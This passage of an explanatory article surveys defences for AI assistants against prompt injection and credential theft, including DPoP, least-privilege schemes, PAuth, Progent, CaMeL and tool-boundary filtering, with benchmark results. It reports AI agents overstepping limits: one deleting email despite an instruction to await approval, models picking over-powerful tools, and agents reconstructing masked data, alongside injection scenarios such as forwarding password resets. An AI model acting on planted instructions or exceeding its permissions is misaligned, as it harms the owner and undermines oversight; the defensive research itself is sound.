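A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth published in 2023, instead makes the token useless to a thief who doesn't also have the right private key. The assistant's software creates this key together with a mathematically linked public key, and keeps the private key secret. When the software requests an access token, it signs the request with the private key and includes the public key. The server that issues the token then ties it to that public key.

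From then on, the software sends the token with each request, along with a short statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the type of request, the web address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The mail service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token. Someone who copies only the token can't produce a valid signature. If they also copy a signed statement, they can at most repeat the same type of request to the same address for a short time, and the service can refuse an identifier it has already seen.

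DPoP would therefore protect the owner if her mail token appeared in a log, an error message or a conversation history, even in the first five minutes. It would not protect her if a thief copied both the token and the private key from the same settings file. She can prevent this by keeping the key in a security chip that never releases it, but an intruder on her computer could still use the chip to sign requests until she removed the intruder.

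It would also have been little use against the agent in Microsoft's case. Someone who holds an application's secret can create a new key pair and request a token tied to it. And if a stranger's email misleads the assistant, the assistant's own software signs the resulting request, just as it signs the ones the owner wants.

DPoP works only if both the client and the service support it, and many messaging credentials are ordinary bearer tokens. A cruder alternative is to accept a key only from certain network addresses. After its breach, Composio limited customers' existing keys to the addresses they had used in the two weeks before the breach. This prevented a thief elsewhere from using a copied key, but it also blocked customers who connected through a new network. This kind of restriction suits a server with a fixed address better than an assistant on a laptop.

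The owner's webhook address and Pushover token don't expire or require a private key, so anyone who copies either one can use it until she replaces it.

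## Least privilege, from service permissions to single actions

The assistant's owner can limit what a thief or a misled model can do by giving the assistant less authority. This matters because she can't make her webhook address expire, and she can't buy a model that ignores every planted instruction.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated two rules for controlling access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under least privilege, a program has only the permissions it needs for its job. Under complete mediation, the system checks every attempt to use a resource, rather than checking only once at setup. Neither rule is much use alone, because checking every call blocks nothing if the program may message anyone, and a narrow permission has no effect on calls that nobody checks. For an agent, complete mediation means checking every tool call, as Surapani and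 colleagues recommend.

Few organisations follow the rule of least privilege closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In the paper's example of the same problem with agents, a common type of GitHub token gives a coding agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires changes, so it is easier to create one broad token and keep using it.

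### When no permission is the smallest

Least privilege is ambiguous when a task has no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. Xu counted one set as smaller than another only if the larger set allows everything the smaller one does. By this definition, about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% on Google's services had no single smallest set.

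For example, two permissions let a program read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. An owner who worries most about damage should choose the read-only permission, while one who worries about disclosure may prefer the narrower permission.

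Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often aren't enough to choose between them. Two permissions that each let a program list and create OAuth grants have the top rating, but one reaches 355 parts of the system and the other 11. Xu also asked six leading models to choose among permissions that were sufficient for a task. In 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, they picked one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the results don't show how often a real assistant would face such a choice. They do suggest that whoever approves a permission should see the alternatives, as Xu recommends.

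### Five places to narrow a permission

A developer can restrict an agent more tightly than the service's own list of permissions allows. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels, which the table applies to the running example. A sub-agent is a second agent that the assistant starts to do part of a task.

| Level | A rule for the assistant | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist | It has no tool for sending email | A planted instruction gets it to write to the accounts department |
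| Whether this step may use a tool | While checking mail for flight changes, it can only alert the owner's phone | The airline's email leads to a post in the team chat |
| Which arguments a call may carry | Every phone alert goes to the owner's key | An alert goes to someone else |
| How much data comes back | For questions about availability, the calendar tool returns busy times without titles | A colleague learns about the oncology appointment |
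| What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that summarises an attachment gets the attachment and no tools | Instructions in the attachment cause a message to go out |

The limit on returned data still works after the model has been misled. If an appointment's title never reaches the model, no instruction can make the model disclose it. The limit also makes the assistant less useful, because if it sees only busy times, it can't tell the owner when her dentist appointment is. The developer could provide titles for some steps and withhold them for others, but then the runtime has to identify the current step. Identifying it is simple for a mail check that runs every ten minutes, but much harder after a request to "sort out the scheduling emails".

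Anyone who steals a credential can bypass all of these rules, so choosing a mail permission that doesn't allow sending protects the owner more than hiding the sending tool from the agent.

### Operators and operations

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to email a summary of Tuesday's meeting to her colleague Priya. The mail provider has a scope that allows the assistant to send messages, but the request implies permission only to send this summary to Priya once.

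*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, which is a kind of action, from an operation, which is that action with its details filled in. OAuth scopes normally cover operators, so the mail provider can check that the assistant may send email, but not that the recipient should be Priya or that one message is enough. If a planted instruction changes the recipient, the call is still within the scope.

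More detailed scopes would not solve this. With 200 colleagues and 50 documents, a provider would need 10,000 scopes to cover every combination. Some details also aren't known when the owner gives permission. If she asks an agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can include exact values in a permission, but according to Sharma and colleagues, the owner would then have to approve every call separately.

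### Deriving permission from the request

Sharma and colleagues propose a system called PAuth that treats the owner's request itself as the permission. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of her request, and the agent sends it to both banks.
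2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the request into a short program. This model reads no outside data, so a planted instruction in a web page or email can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the call that the bank should expect. For Chase, this is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is over $1,000. Sharma and colleagues call this description a slice.
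4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure together with a record of where it came from. The agent can pass on this signed record but can't alter it.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature and calculates that the transfer should be $300. It accepts a request for that amount. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether she wants that transfer.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that didn't match the tasks, for instance by changing the recipient or skipping a condition. When the requests stated every detail, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks without prompting the user. It prompted the user about all 634 unwanted calls, so the outcome in real use would depend on the user's answer. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a prompt. The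 other 29 left out details or told the agent to look them up in a file or web page. Translating a request cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and every service involved has to do its own translation.

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth and the benchmark, and scripted its unwanted calls. The results are good evidence that the matching works, but weaker evidence about the translation, because nobody tried to word a request so that the model would translate it too broadly.

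Surapani and colleagues raise the objection that a manipulated request could produce too broad a permission. PAuth relies on the request being unambiguous and on the user having reviewed it carefully. If the request refers to an address in a file, PAuth prompts her about the address. The agent can avoid this prompt by looking up the address first and asking her to sign a reworded request with the address highlighted. If an attacker has changed the address in the file, she will authorise a message to the attacker unless she notices the change.

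Vague requests have a similar problem. If the owner says "let everyone know I'm delayed", the translation has to specify who "everyone" is. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation will almost always block a legitimate call, since it is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number by accident. This argument is convincing for account numbers but less so for a team chat with six channels, where a wrong guess could easily be the channel an attacker wants.

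PAuth also fits messages less well than payments. Chase can work out a quarter of $1,200, but a mail provider can't work out what the summary for Priya should say. PAuth treats anything a model writes as unpredictable and asks the user about it, so it would probably ask about most messages that an assistant composes. The service also has to see the text of the request. An organisation can use a separate program to run PAuth in front of a service that doesn't support it, but it then has to trust that program with its OAuth tokens.

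### Rules that change during a task

An owner can get some of the same protection without changes to the messaging service. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy check that sits between an agent and its tools. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

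A planted instruction could manipulate the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can determine mathematically whether the proposed rules allow any call that the old rules didn't. Progent automatically applies changes that allow no new calls, and any other change needs approval.

In the Progent paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed to her. At first, the agent can only search for that email. The list includes sending her a summary of her recent emails on Slack, so Progent requests approval for three more tools. Once the agent has looked up her Slack name, Progent restricts Slack messages to her alone, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. Even if the planted instruction had also led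 the model that writes the rules to allow the email, the new rule would still have needed approval.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their tasks on both. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person would not have been asked very often.

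The approver can be a person or an automatic setting. One setting approves everything, which would remove most of the protection against a fooled rule writer. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but allows any text, so it would not stop a harmful message to that recipient.

### The same bad request under four conditions

Comparing policies is difficult because models vary. If an agent tries to delete a file in one run and only reads it in the next, a policy in use during the second run may look effective when it had nothing to stop. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this with a method called paired replay. A model works on a task and reads material containing a planted instruction. The test software records the model's next request and submits exactly that request under four conditions, resetting the simulated service each time:

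- Broad token: the service checks that the token is valid but does not restrict actions.
- Scoped token: the token lists the actions and resources that the task needs.
- DPoP-bound token: the token has the same restrictions and works only with the right private key.
- External policy engine: a separate program, Open Policy Agent, compares the request with the task's permissions, and the service refuses the request if it gets no clear answer.

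The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted each scenario ten times. These attempts produced 6,374 valid decisions, each made after the model had read a planted instruction.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed under each of the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
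| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, the service executed 1,649 of them, and the rest failed for other reasons. Under each of the three narrower conditions, it executed none. The requests were identical in every condition, so the narrower permissions blocked them without making the models any harder to mislead.

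Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly working check should produce these zeros. Researchers listed the permitted actions for each scenario by hand, and every planted instruction asked for something outside that list. The experiment therefore didn't test the harder task of producing a correct list from an owner's ordinary request. It also can't show whether DPoP or an external policy engine adds protection beyond a scoped token, because the scoped token alone stopped every harmful request and this part of the study included no token theft.

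The narrower conditions blocked no permitted requests. After blocking a harmful request, the test software gave the model one more turn. Qwen3 always continued safely, while Mistral did so only about 54% of the time. None of Mistral's other turns led to a harmful action, so most were presumably invalid or achieved nothing. Continuing safely doesn't mean that the model finished the task, which the main experiment didn't measure.

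Hagverdiyev ran a smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks with one of the models. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. But the model completed the user's task in only 5 of the runs with broad permissions and 6 of the runs with narrow ones, so the test provides little evidence about whether narrow permissions interfere with useful work.

### Leaving the choice to the model

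A developer might give an agent both narrow and broad tools and expect it to use the narrow ones when they are enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools that can each complete the task, but three have more power than the task needs. In a calendar task, for example, a model might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that can also open the user's email and files.

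Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite this result as a reason to show agents the downsides of their permissions.

The models were much more likely to use a powerful tool after an ordinary one returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in another 35, it switched after two failed.

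General safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. It made one model much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but that model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy on the same scenarios. They labeled each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the share of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. However, the model often tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. The share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to prefer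 low privileges and retry failed tools raised this share to 51.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without labels or instructions it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is sensible for an agent with access to a company's mail, but it may not suit an owner waiting for a flight alert.

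The exact rates depend on the test setup. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the later one. Newer versions of the models may do better. But if the broad tools aren't available, a developer doesn't have to predict whether a model will choose them.

### A tool with one recipient

A wrapper is a connector that offers the model only a small part of what its credential permits. Twilio's *Rogue Agents*, a post promoting the company's own tools for building assistants, recommends putting one between the model and a service that sends texts. Twilio compares a language model to a shopper's web browser. An online shop doesn't let the browser set a product's price, because the shopper could change it. Likewise, the wrapper should look up the recipient's phone number itself instead of accepting one from the model.

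Suppose an agent has a token that lets it send one message a second to anyone. A planted instruction makes it start sending, and someone revokes the token 30 minutes later. By then, the agent could have sent 30 × 60 = 1,800 messages to as many as 1,800 people. If it could use the token only through a wrapper with one fixed recipient and a limit of 20 evenly spaced messages an hour, it could have sent only 10 messages, all to one person.

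The figure of 10 assumes the wrapper spaces messages three minutes apart. A wrapper that only counts messages in each hour would allow all 20 in the first minute. If its count resets on the hour, the agent could send 20 messages at 2:59 and another 20 at 3:01.

Faster revocation helps too. If someone had revoked the token after three minutes, the agent could have sent 180 messages without the wrapper and one with it. Those 180 messages could still have reached 180 people, so fixing the recipient matters more than revoking the token quickly.

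For the phone alerts in the running example, the wrapper's policy could be as short as this:

```
Tool:       alert_owner(text)
Recipient:  the owner's Pushover key, set in code
Priority:   normal, set in code

Refuse the call if:
  - it has any argument other than text
  - the text is over 200 characters or contains a web address
  - the last alert was less than 3 minutes ago
  - 30 alerts have already gone out today
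  - the wrapper cannot read its record of past alerts

Record every call, whether sent or refused.
```

The model can't redirect an alert because the tool has no argument for a recipient, and it can't send one of Pushover's repeating emergency alerts because the code sets the priority. Without the daily limit, one alert every three minutes would add up to 480 a day. Under the rule about the wrapper's own records, a damaged file stops the alerts instead of removing the limits.

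As with a broker, the agent must not be able to read the wrapper's credential. Otherwise, if the agent can run its own code, a planted instruction could get it to contact Pushover directly and bypass every rule in the policy.

### What narrow permissions cost

Strict rules sometimes block messages that the owner wants. If the airline changes her flight and then changes the gate a minute later, this wrapper will block the second alert, and she may go to the wrong gate. The developer could fix this case by having the wrapper hold the alert for two minutes, but each such exception makes the policy longer and harder to check.

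Asking the owner about every doubtful call reduces wrong refusals but interrupts her. In the PAuth benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks need at least three calls and 26 need at least five. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who have to confirm each call will eventually turn on automatic approval. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the users weren't necessarily careless, but someone who has just approved many reasonable requests in a row is probably not reading the next one very closely.

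Policies also need updating whenever the owner changes phones, joins another team or wants the assistant to handle hotel bookings. People notice when rules have become too narrow because something stops working, but overly broad rules tend to stay because they cause no trouble until someone exploits them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest regular reviews based on the agent's records. Software would propose removing unused permissions and making permanent those the agent requests in most tasks, and the owner would decide.

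### Harm spread over many permitted calls

A policy that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over many calls. Suppose the assistant may tell colleagues whether its owner is free at a particular time. One answer reveals very little. But if her working week has 50 one-hour slots, a colleague can use 50 permitted questions to reconstruct the whole week, including the hour she sets aside every Friday for the hospital.

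Repeating an identical call can also cause harm. In a pilot for Hagverdiyev's study, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scoped token allowed both because it specified what the agent could do but not how often. PAuth has a related gap because it relies on each service to stop an agent from reusing an approved call in another session. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

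A simple counter, like the one in the wrapper, helps with repeated messages. For information that an agent gathers over time, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more elaborate scheme called elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a few permanent permissions and can temporarily borrow others from a range that its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. In their example, permission to write uses three times as much of the budget as permission to read, and borrowing uses more if the agent makes many requests in a short time. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all the permissions it has borrowed.

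The budget limits the total permissions an agent can borrow over any period, weighted by their power and by how long the agent holds them. That total can't exceed the starting budget plus any refills and anything the owner adds, so an agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large request into small ones.

The scheme also tracks what the agent has already read, and forbids any session from combining untrusted material, sensitive data and a way to send information out. Returning a permission doesn't clear the record, because the model may still have the data in its input. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction gets a coding agent to borrow access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The scheme then stops the agent from publishing any of the code, even after it has lost access to the repositories.

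Nobody has yet tested the scheme with a real agent, and the researchers chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate how the scheme works. They also point out that a disclosure can take seconds, so limiting how long an agent has access doesn't limit the harm it can do in that time.

Under the ban on combinations, the assistant in the running example could no longer post in the team chat once it had read strangers' emails and its owner's calendar in the same session. This would stop a planted instruction from making the assistant publish her appointments, but it would also stop the assistant from telling her team that her flight has moved and she will miss the ten o'clock meeting, unless she approves that message herself.

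## Permitted messages with harmful content: separating data and asking a person

Suppose the assistant posts in its owner's team chat through a wrapper that fixes the channel and allows one post an hour. On Monday it posts "Out Friday morning for my oncology follow-up". The tool, the recipients and the rate are all within the rules, as they would be if it falsely posted that Thursday's budget meeting was cancelled. The wrapper can count characters and reject web addresses, but it can't tell whether a message reveals a secret or is false.

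Software can often catch a secret in a message by tracking where the words came from, without judging what they mean. A lie is harder to catch because it can come from a source the assistant is supposed to use, so someone who knows the facts may have to read the message.

### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes when an attacker can use a planted instruction to steal data. The agent must have access to private data, read text that an attacker could have written, and be able to send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

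A single mail connector can meet all three conditions. In Willison's example, a stranger emails an assistant, claims its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address, and asks it to delete them afterwards. The mailbox contains the private data, the stranger's email is the untrusted text, and forwarding sends the data out. Willison notes that companies usually fix such leaks in their own products quickly, but they can't protect someone who combines tools from several companies.

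The assistant in the running example also meets the three conditions. Its webhook reaches only colleagues, so an outsider would need an extra step to collect the data, such as a link whose preview contacts the outsider's server.

An agent that can only send plain-text alerts to its owner's phone reads the same mail and calendar but can't send them to a stranger, as long as the model can't set the web address of an alert's icon. An owner therefore has to know in detail what each tool can do.

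The conditions are too lenient as a general test of safety because they cover only theft by an attacker. They don't cover a prankster who gets the assistant to report a false 7:15 departure, since nothing is stolen. They also don't cover the oncology post if it happens without an attacker, as it could if a model mentioned the appointment just to explain the absence.

The three-condition test can also be too strict, because it is based on what an agent could do, not on which information goes to whom. If a colleague emails an AI assistant's owner to ask whether she is free at four, the assistant has to read the email, check her private calendar and reply. All three conditions hold, but answering "yes" is harmless and is one of the reasons she has an assistant.

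### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea beyond theft. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a booking. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer provides another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state because his own conditions covered only theft.

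Meta applies the rule to an agent that manages email. The table adds what each solution would mean for the assistant.

| What the developer restricts | Meta's solution for an email agent | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It misses the airline's email about the 7:15 departure |
| Private data | It has no access to sensitive data or systems | It can't read the mailbox or calendar, so it has almost nothing to do |
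| Communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It alerts the owner freely but asks before posting in the team chat |

Restricting communication is the best option for the assistant. An agent that can alert only its owner already complies with the rule, because the owner is a trusted recipient. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its response, such as a false departure time.

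The phrase "trusted recipients" doesn't specify what information the recipients are trusted with. The owner trusts her colleagues in the team chat with her meeting times but not with her diagnosis. If she marks the channel as trusted, the oncology post complies with the rule.

Willison later also objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state as safe, although it can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent might read a gym's public feedback form and post urgent reports in the staff chat. A stranger could use the form to make the agent announce that the building is closed. In the accompanying text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and recommends keeping other protections such as least privilege.

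Because the rule applies to a session, an agent can sometimes give up one property to gain another. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The runtime has to make that switch, because a misled model might not. Starting a new session helps only if nothing carries over from the old one. If the assistant saves notes from a stranger's email and loads them the next morning, the new session contains the stranger's text.

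The rule can be too strict for urgent alerts if a developer requires approval for every message. A request at six in the morning to approve the flight alert would wake the owner just as the alert would, and would have to show her the same departure time. Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to agents working in the background, where approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Fixing the plan before reading

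Information-flow control labels each piece of data and restricts where it may go. It can allow the answer about four o'clock and block the oncology post, even though the same agent writes both. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in 2023. In that design, a planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a separate reading model that has no tools.

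Suppose the owner says, "Send Priya a summary of Tuesday's meeting. Her address is in the notes." With CaMeL, the task would go as follows:

1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, gets Priya's address and a summary from them, and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them where the planning model can't read them.
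3. The reading model finds the address in the notes and writes the summary. It can return text to the interpreter but can't call a tool.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the notes inherits their labels, including the address.
5. Before sending the email, a policy check compares these labels with the recipient and the rules for sending. If the owner has already approved the address, the email goes out. Otherwise, the runtime can ask her.

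Suppose a stranger adds a request to the notes to email the owner's calendar to someone else. The request has no effect because the program has no step that reads the calendar. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL, a planted instruction that reaches the reading model can only alter a value.

But the stranger could change a value by replacing Priya's address with their own. In Willison's original design, the summary would then go to the stranger. CaMeL prevents this by labeling the address as coming from the notes, so its check doesn't accept the address as trusted.

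*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) illustrates a simple way to compare labels, using U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. In the running example, the airline's email would have the label set {U} and a calendar title {S}, so an alert that uses both would have {U, S}.

Each tool accepts only certain labels. If the owner's phone accepts {U, S} and the team chat accepts only {U}, the assistant can send her the combined alert but can't post it in the chat. It can still post the new flight time there, because that is labeled only {U}. The rule keeps the calendar title out of the chat whether a stranger asked for it or the model included it by mistake.

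### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with nine attacks on each. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. When there was no attack, it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. The developers of TypeGuard, a rival system, found that CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policy checks on. They say that many of these tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

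The fixed plan provides much of the protection even without policy checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs an action that a normal plan for the task doesn't contain.

An open-ended request can weaken this protection. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Text in the file could then determine which tool the program used, and two attacks succeeded that way with the policy checks off. An owner who told her assistant to follow the instructions in Priya's next email could create the same problem.

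Planted text can also get through when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, another coordinates the work, and a notification agent sends the message. Each agent runs CaMeL separately.

The coordinating agent puts the summary into a sentence that tells the notification agent what to send. The notification agent treats the whole sentence, including text an attacker planted in the database, as an instruction from its user. Its planning model therefore adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data separately. In their system, multi-CaMeL, the interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output.

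In tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

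The 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without CaMeL, the rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. For an owner whose assistant runs on a strong model, CaMeL adds little protection on these tests and considerably reduces the useful work the assistant can do. The better argument for CaMeL is that it may stop attacks the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't mean it is immune, since other researchers have found attacks that work on every leading model they tested. They also ran these tests without policies on where data may go, so the results show the value of fixed plans but not of labels.

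Other researchers are trying to make the labels more reliable and less restrictive. *CaMeLoT* combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss information revealed by something that didn't happen. For example, a program might start with the answer "yes" and change it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. CaMeL adds the secret label when the answer changes. If the balance is high, the answer stays "yes" without a label, and the program can send it out.

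Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a small programming language that labels values in this situation correctly. They proved its guarantees with software that checks mathematical proofs. Randori's plan can also mark an untrusted value as trusted, in an explicit step that a reviewer can see. On the banking tasks, Randori completed about twice as many as CaMeL did with policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

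### False statements from permitted sources

Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment described there. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, the researchers who built CaMeL found that a similar attack worked against their own system and considered it outside the threats they meant to stop. The labels can't distinguish a genuine request from a false one in the same file because both have the same origin.

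A flight alert has the same weakness, because its departure time comes from an email. The time is labeled "untrusted" whether the email came from the airline or a prankster. A policy could accept only email from the airline's verified address, which would stop the prankster but wouldn't catch a mistake by the airline or by the reading model, such as changing 7:15 to 17:15.

Labels work best when the agent's tools have a clear meaning, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out about CaMeL. A call to an email tool has a recipient that a policy can check. If an agent operates a chat application through its screen, the runtime receives only clicks and keystrokes, so it is much harder to tell which click sends private data to whom.

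Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he finds some permission systems difficult even after two decades working on application security. A developer could provide defaults, such as keeping calendar titles out of every group chat, and let the owner make exceptions.

### Filtering data at the tool boundary

CaMeL requires a developer to build the agent around a fixed plan. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that leaves the agent as it is and controls what passes between it and its tools. Like the wrapper in the running example, this system checks outgoing calls, but it also edits the service's responses before the model can read them.

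The person responsible for the data decides the maximum that any agent may see or change. A developer can give a particular agent less access, but not more. When the agent makes a call, the system refuses it, holds it for a decision, or allows it, sometimes after narrowing the request. If the call is allowed, the system removes forbidden records and fields from the response and masks text, such as passwords, that matches certain patterns.

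Millstone and colleagues tested this with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track technical work and support requests. A run failed if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. Another model judged whether the agent had done the requested job.

| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same rules plus the boundary |
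|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data in the model's input | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested job done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the agents' answers more discreet but barely reduced the amount of protected data they read. A messaging agent could still send that data in a later message. When another model reviewed the answers of the agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was still 58.6%, because the review came after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

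The drop from 79.1% to 60.9% doesn't show how much ordinary work the boundary would block, because Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which it should often intervene. Of the 71 tasks, 12 asked for something the boundary was supposed to refuse or hold. The share of runs that did useful work without a failure or a judged disclosure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

These results come from researchers at Redpanda, which develops the system, and the tests didn't cover messaging. Still, the results suggest that removing data before the model reads it works much better than telling the model to keep it secret.

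But a model can sometimes work out the removed data from other information. In four runs with the boundary, the answer contained an exact email address that the model had never received, because the agent had reconstructed it from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another run, the agent searched a hidden field and used the number of matching records to learn what the field contained. The owner's assistant could infer her appointment from a hospital's parking confirmation.

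Filtering does nothing about the false cancellation of Thursday's meeting, because the assistant doesn't need any protected data to write it.

### Telling an agent to wait and making it wait

The owner can catch both kinds of bad message because she knows that her appointment is private and that the meeting is going ahead. But she can only stop a message if she sees it before it goes out.

In February 2026, a researcher at Meta told an AI agent to wait for approval before acting on email, but the agent deleted email anyway. An instruction to wait is only text in the model's input, so the model can misread it or give more weight to later text. The instruction can also disappear if the runtime shortens a long conversation.

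Willison's three conditions don't cover this kind of accident, because deleting email doesn't send data to anyone. Meta's rule does in principle, because an agent that reads strangers' mail in a private mailbox and can delete messages has all three properties and so needs supervision. But supervision is not reliable if it depends on the model remembering to ask.

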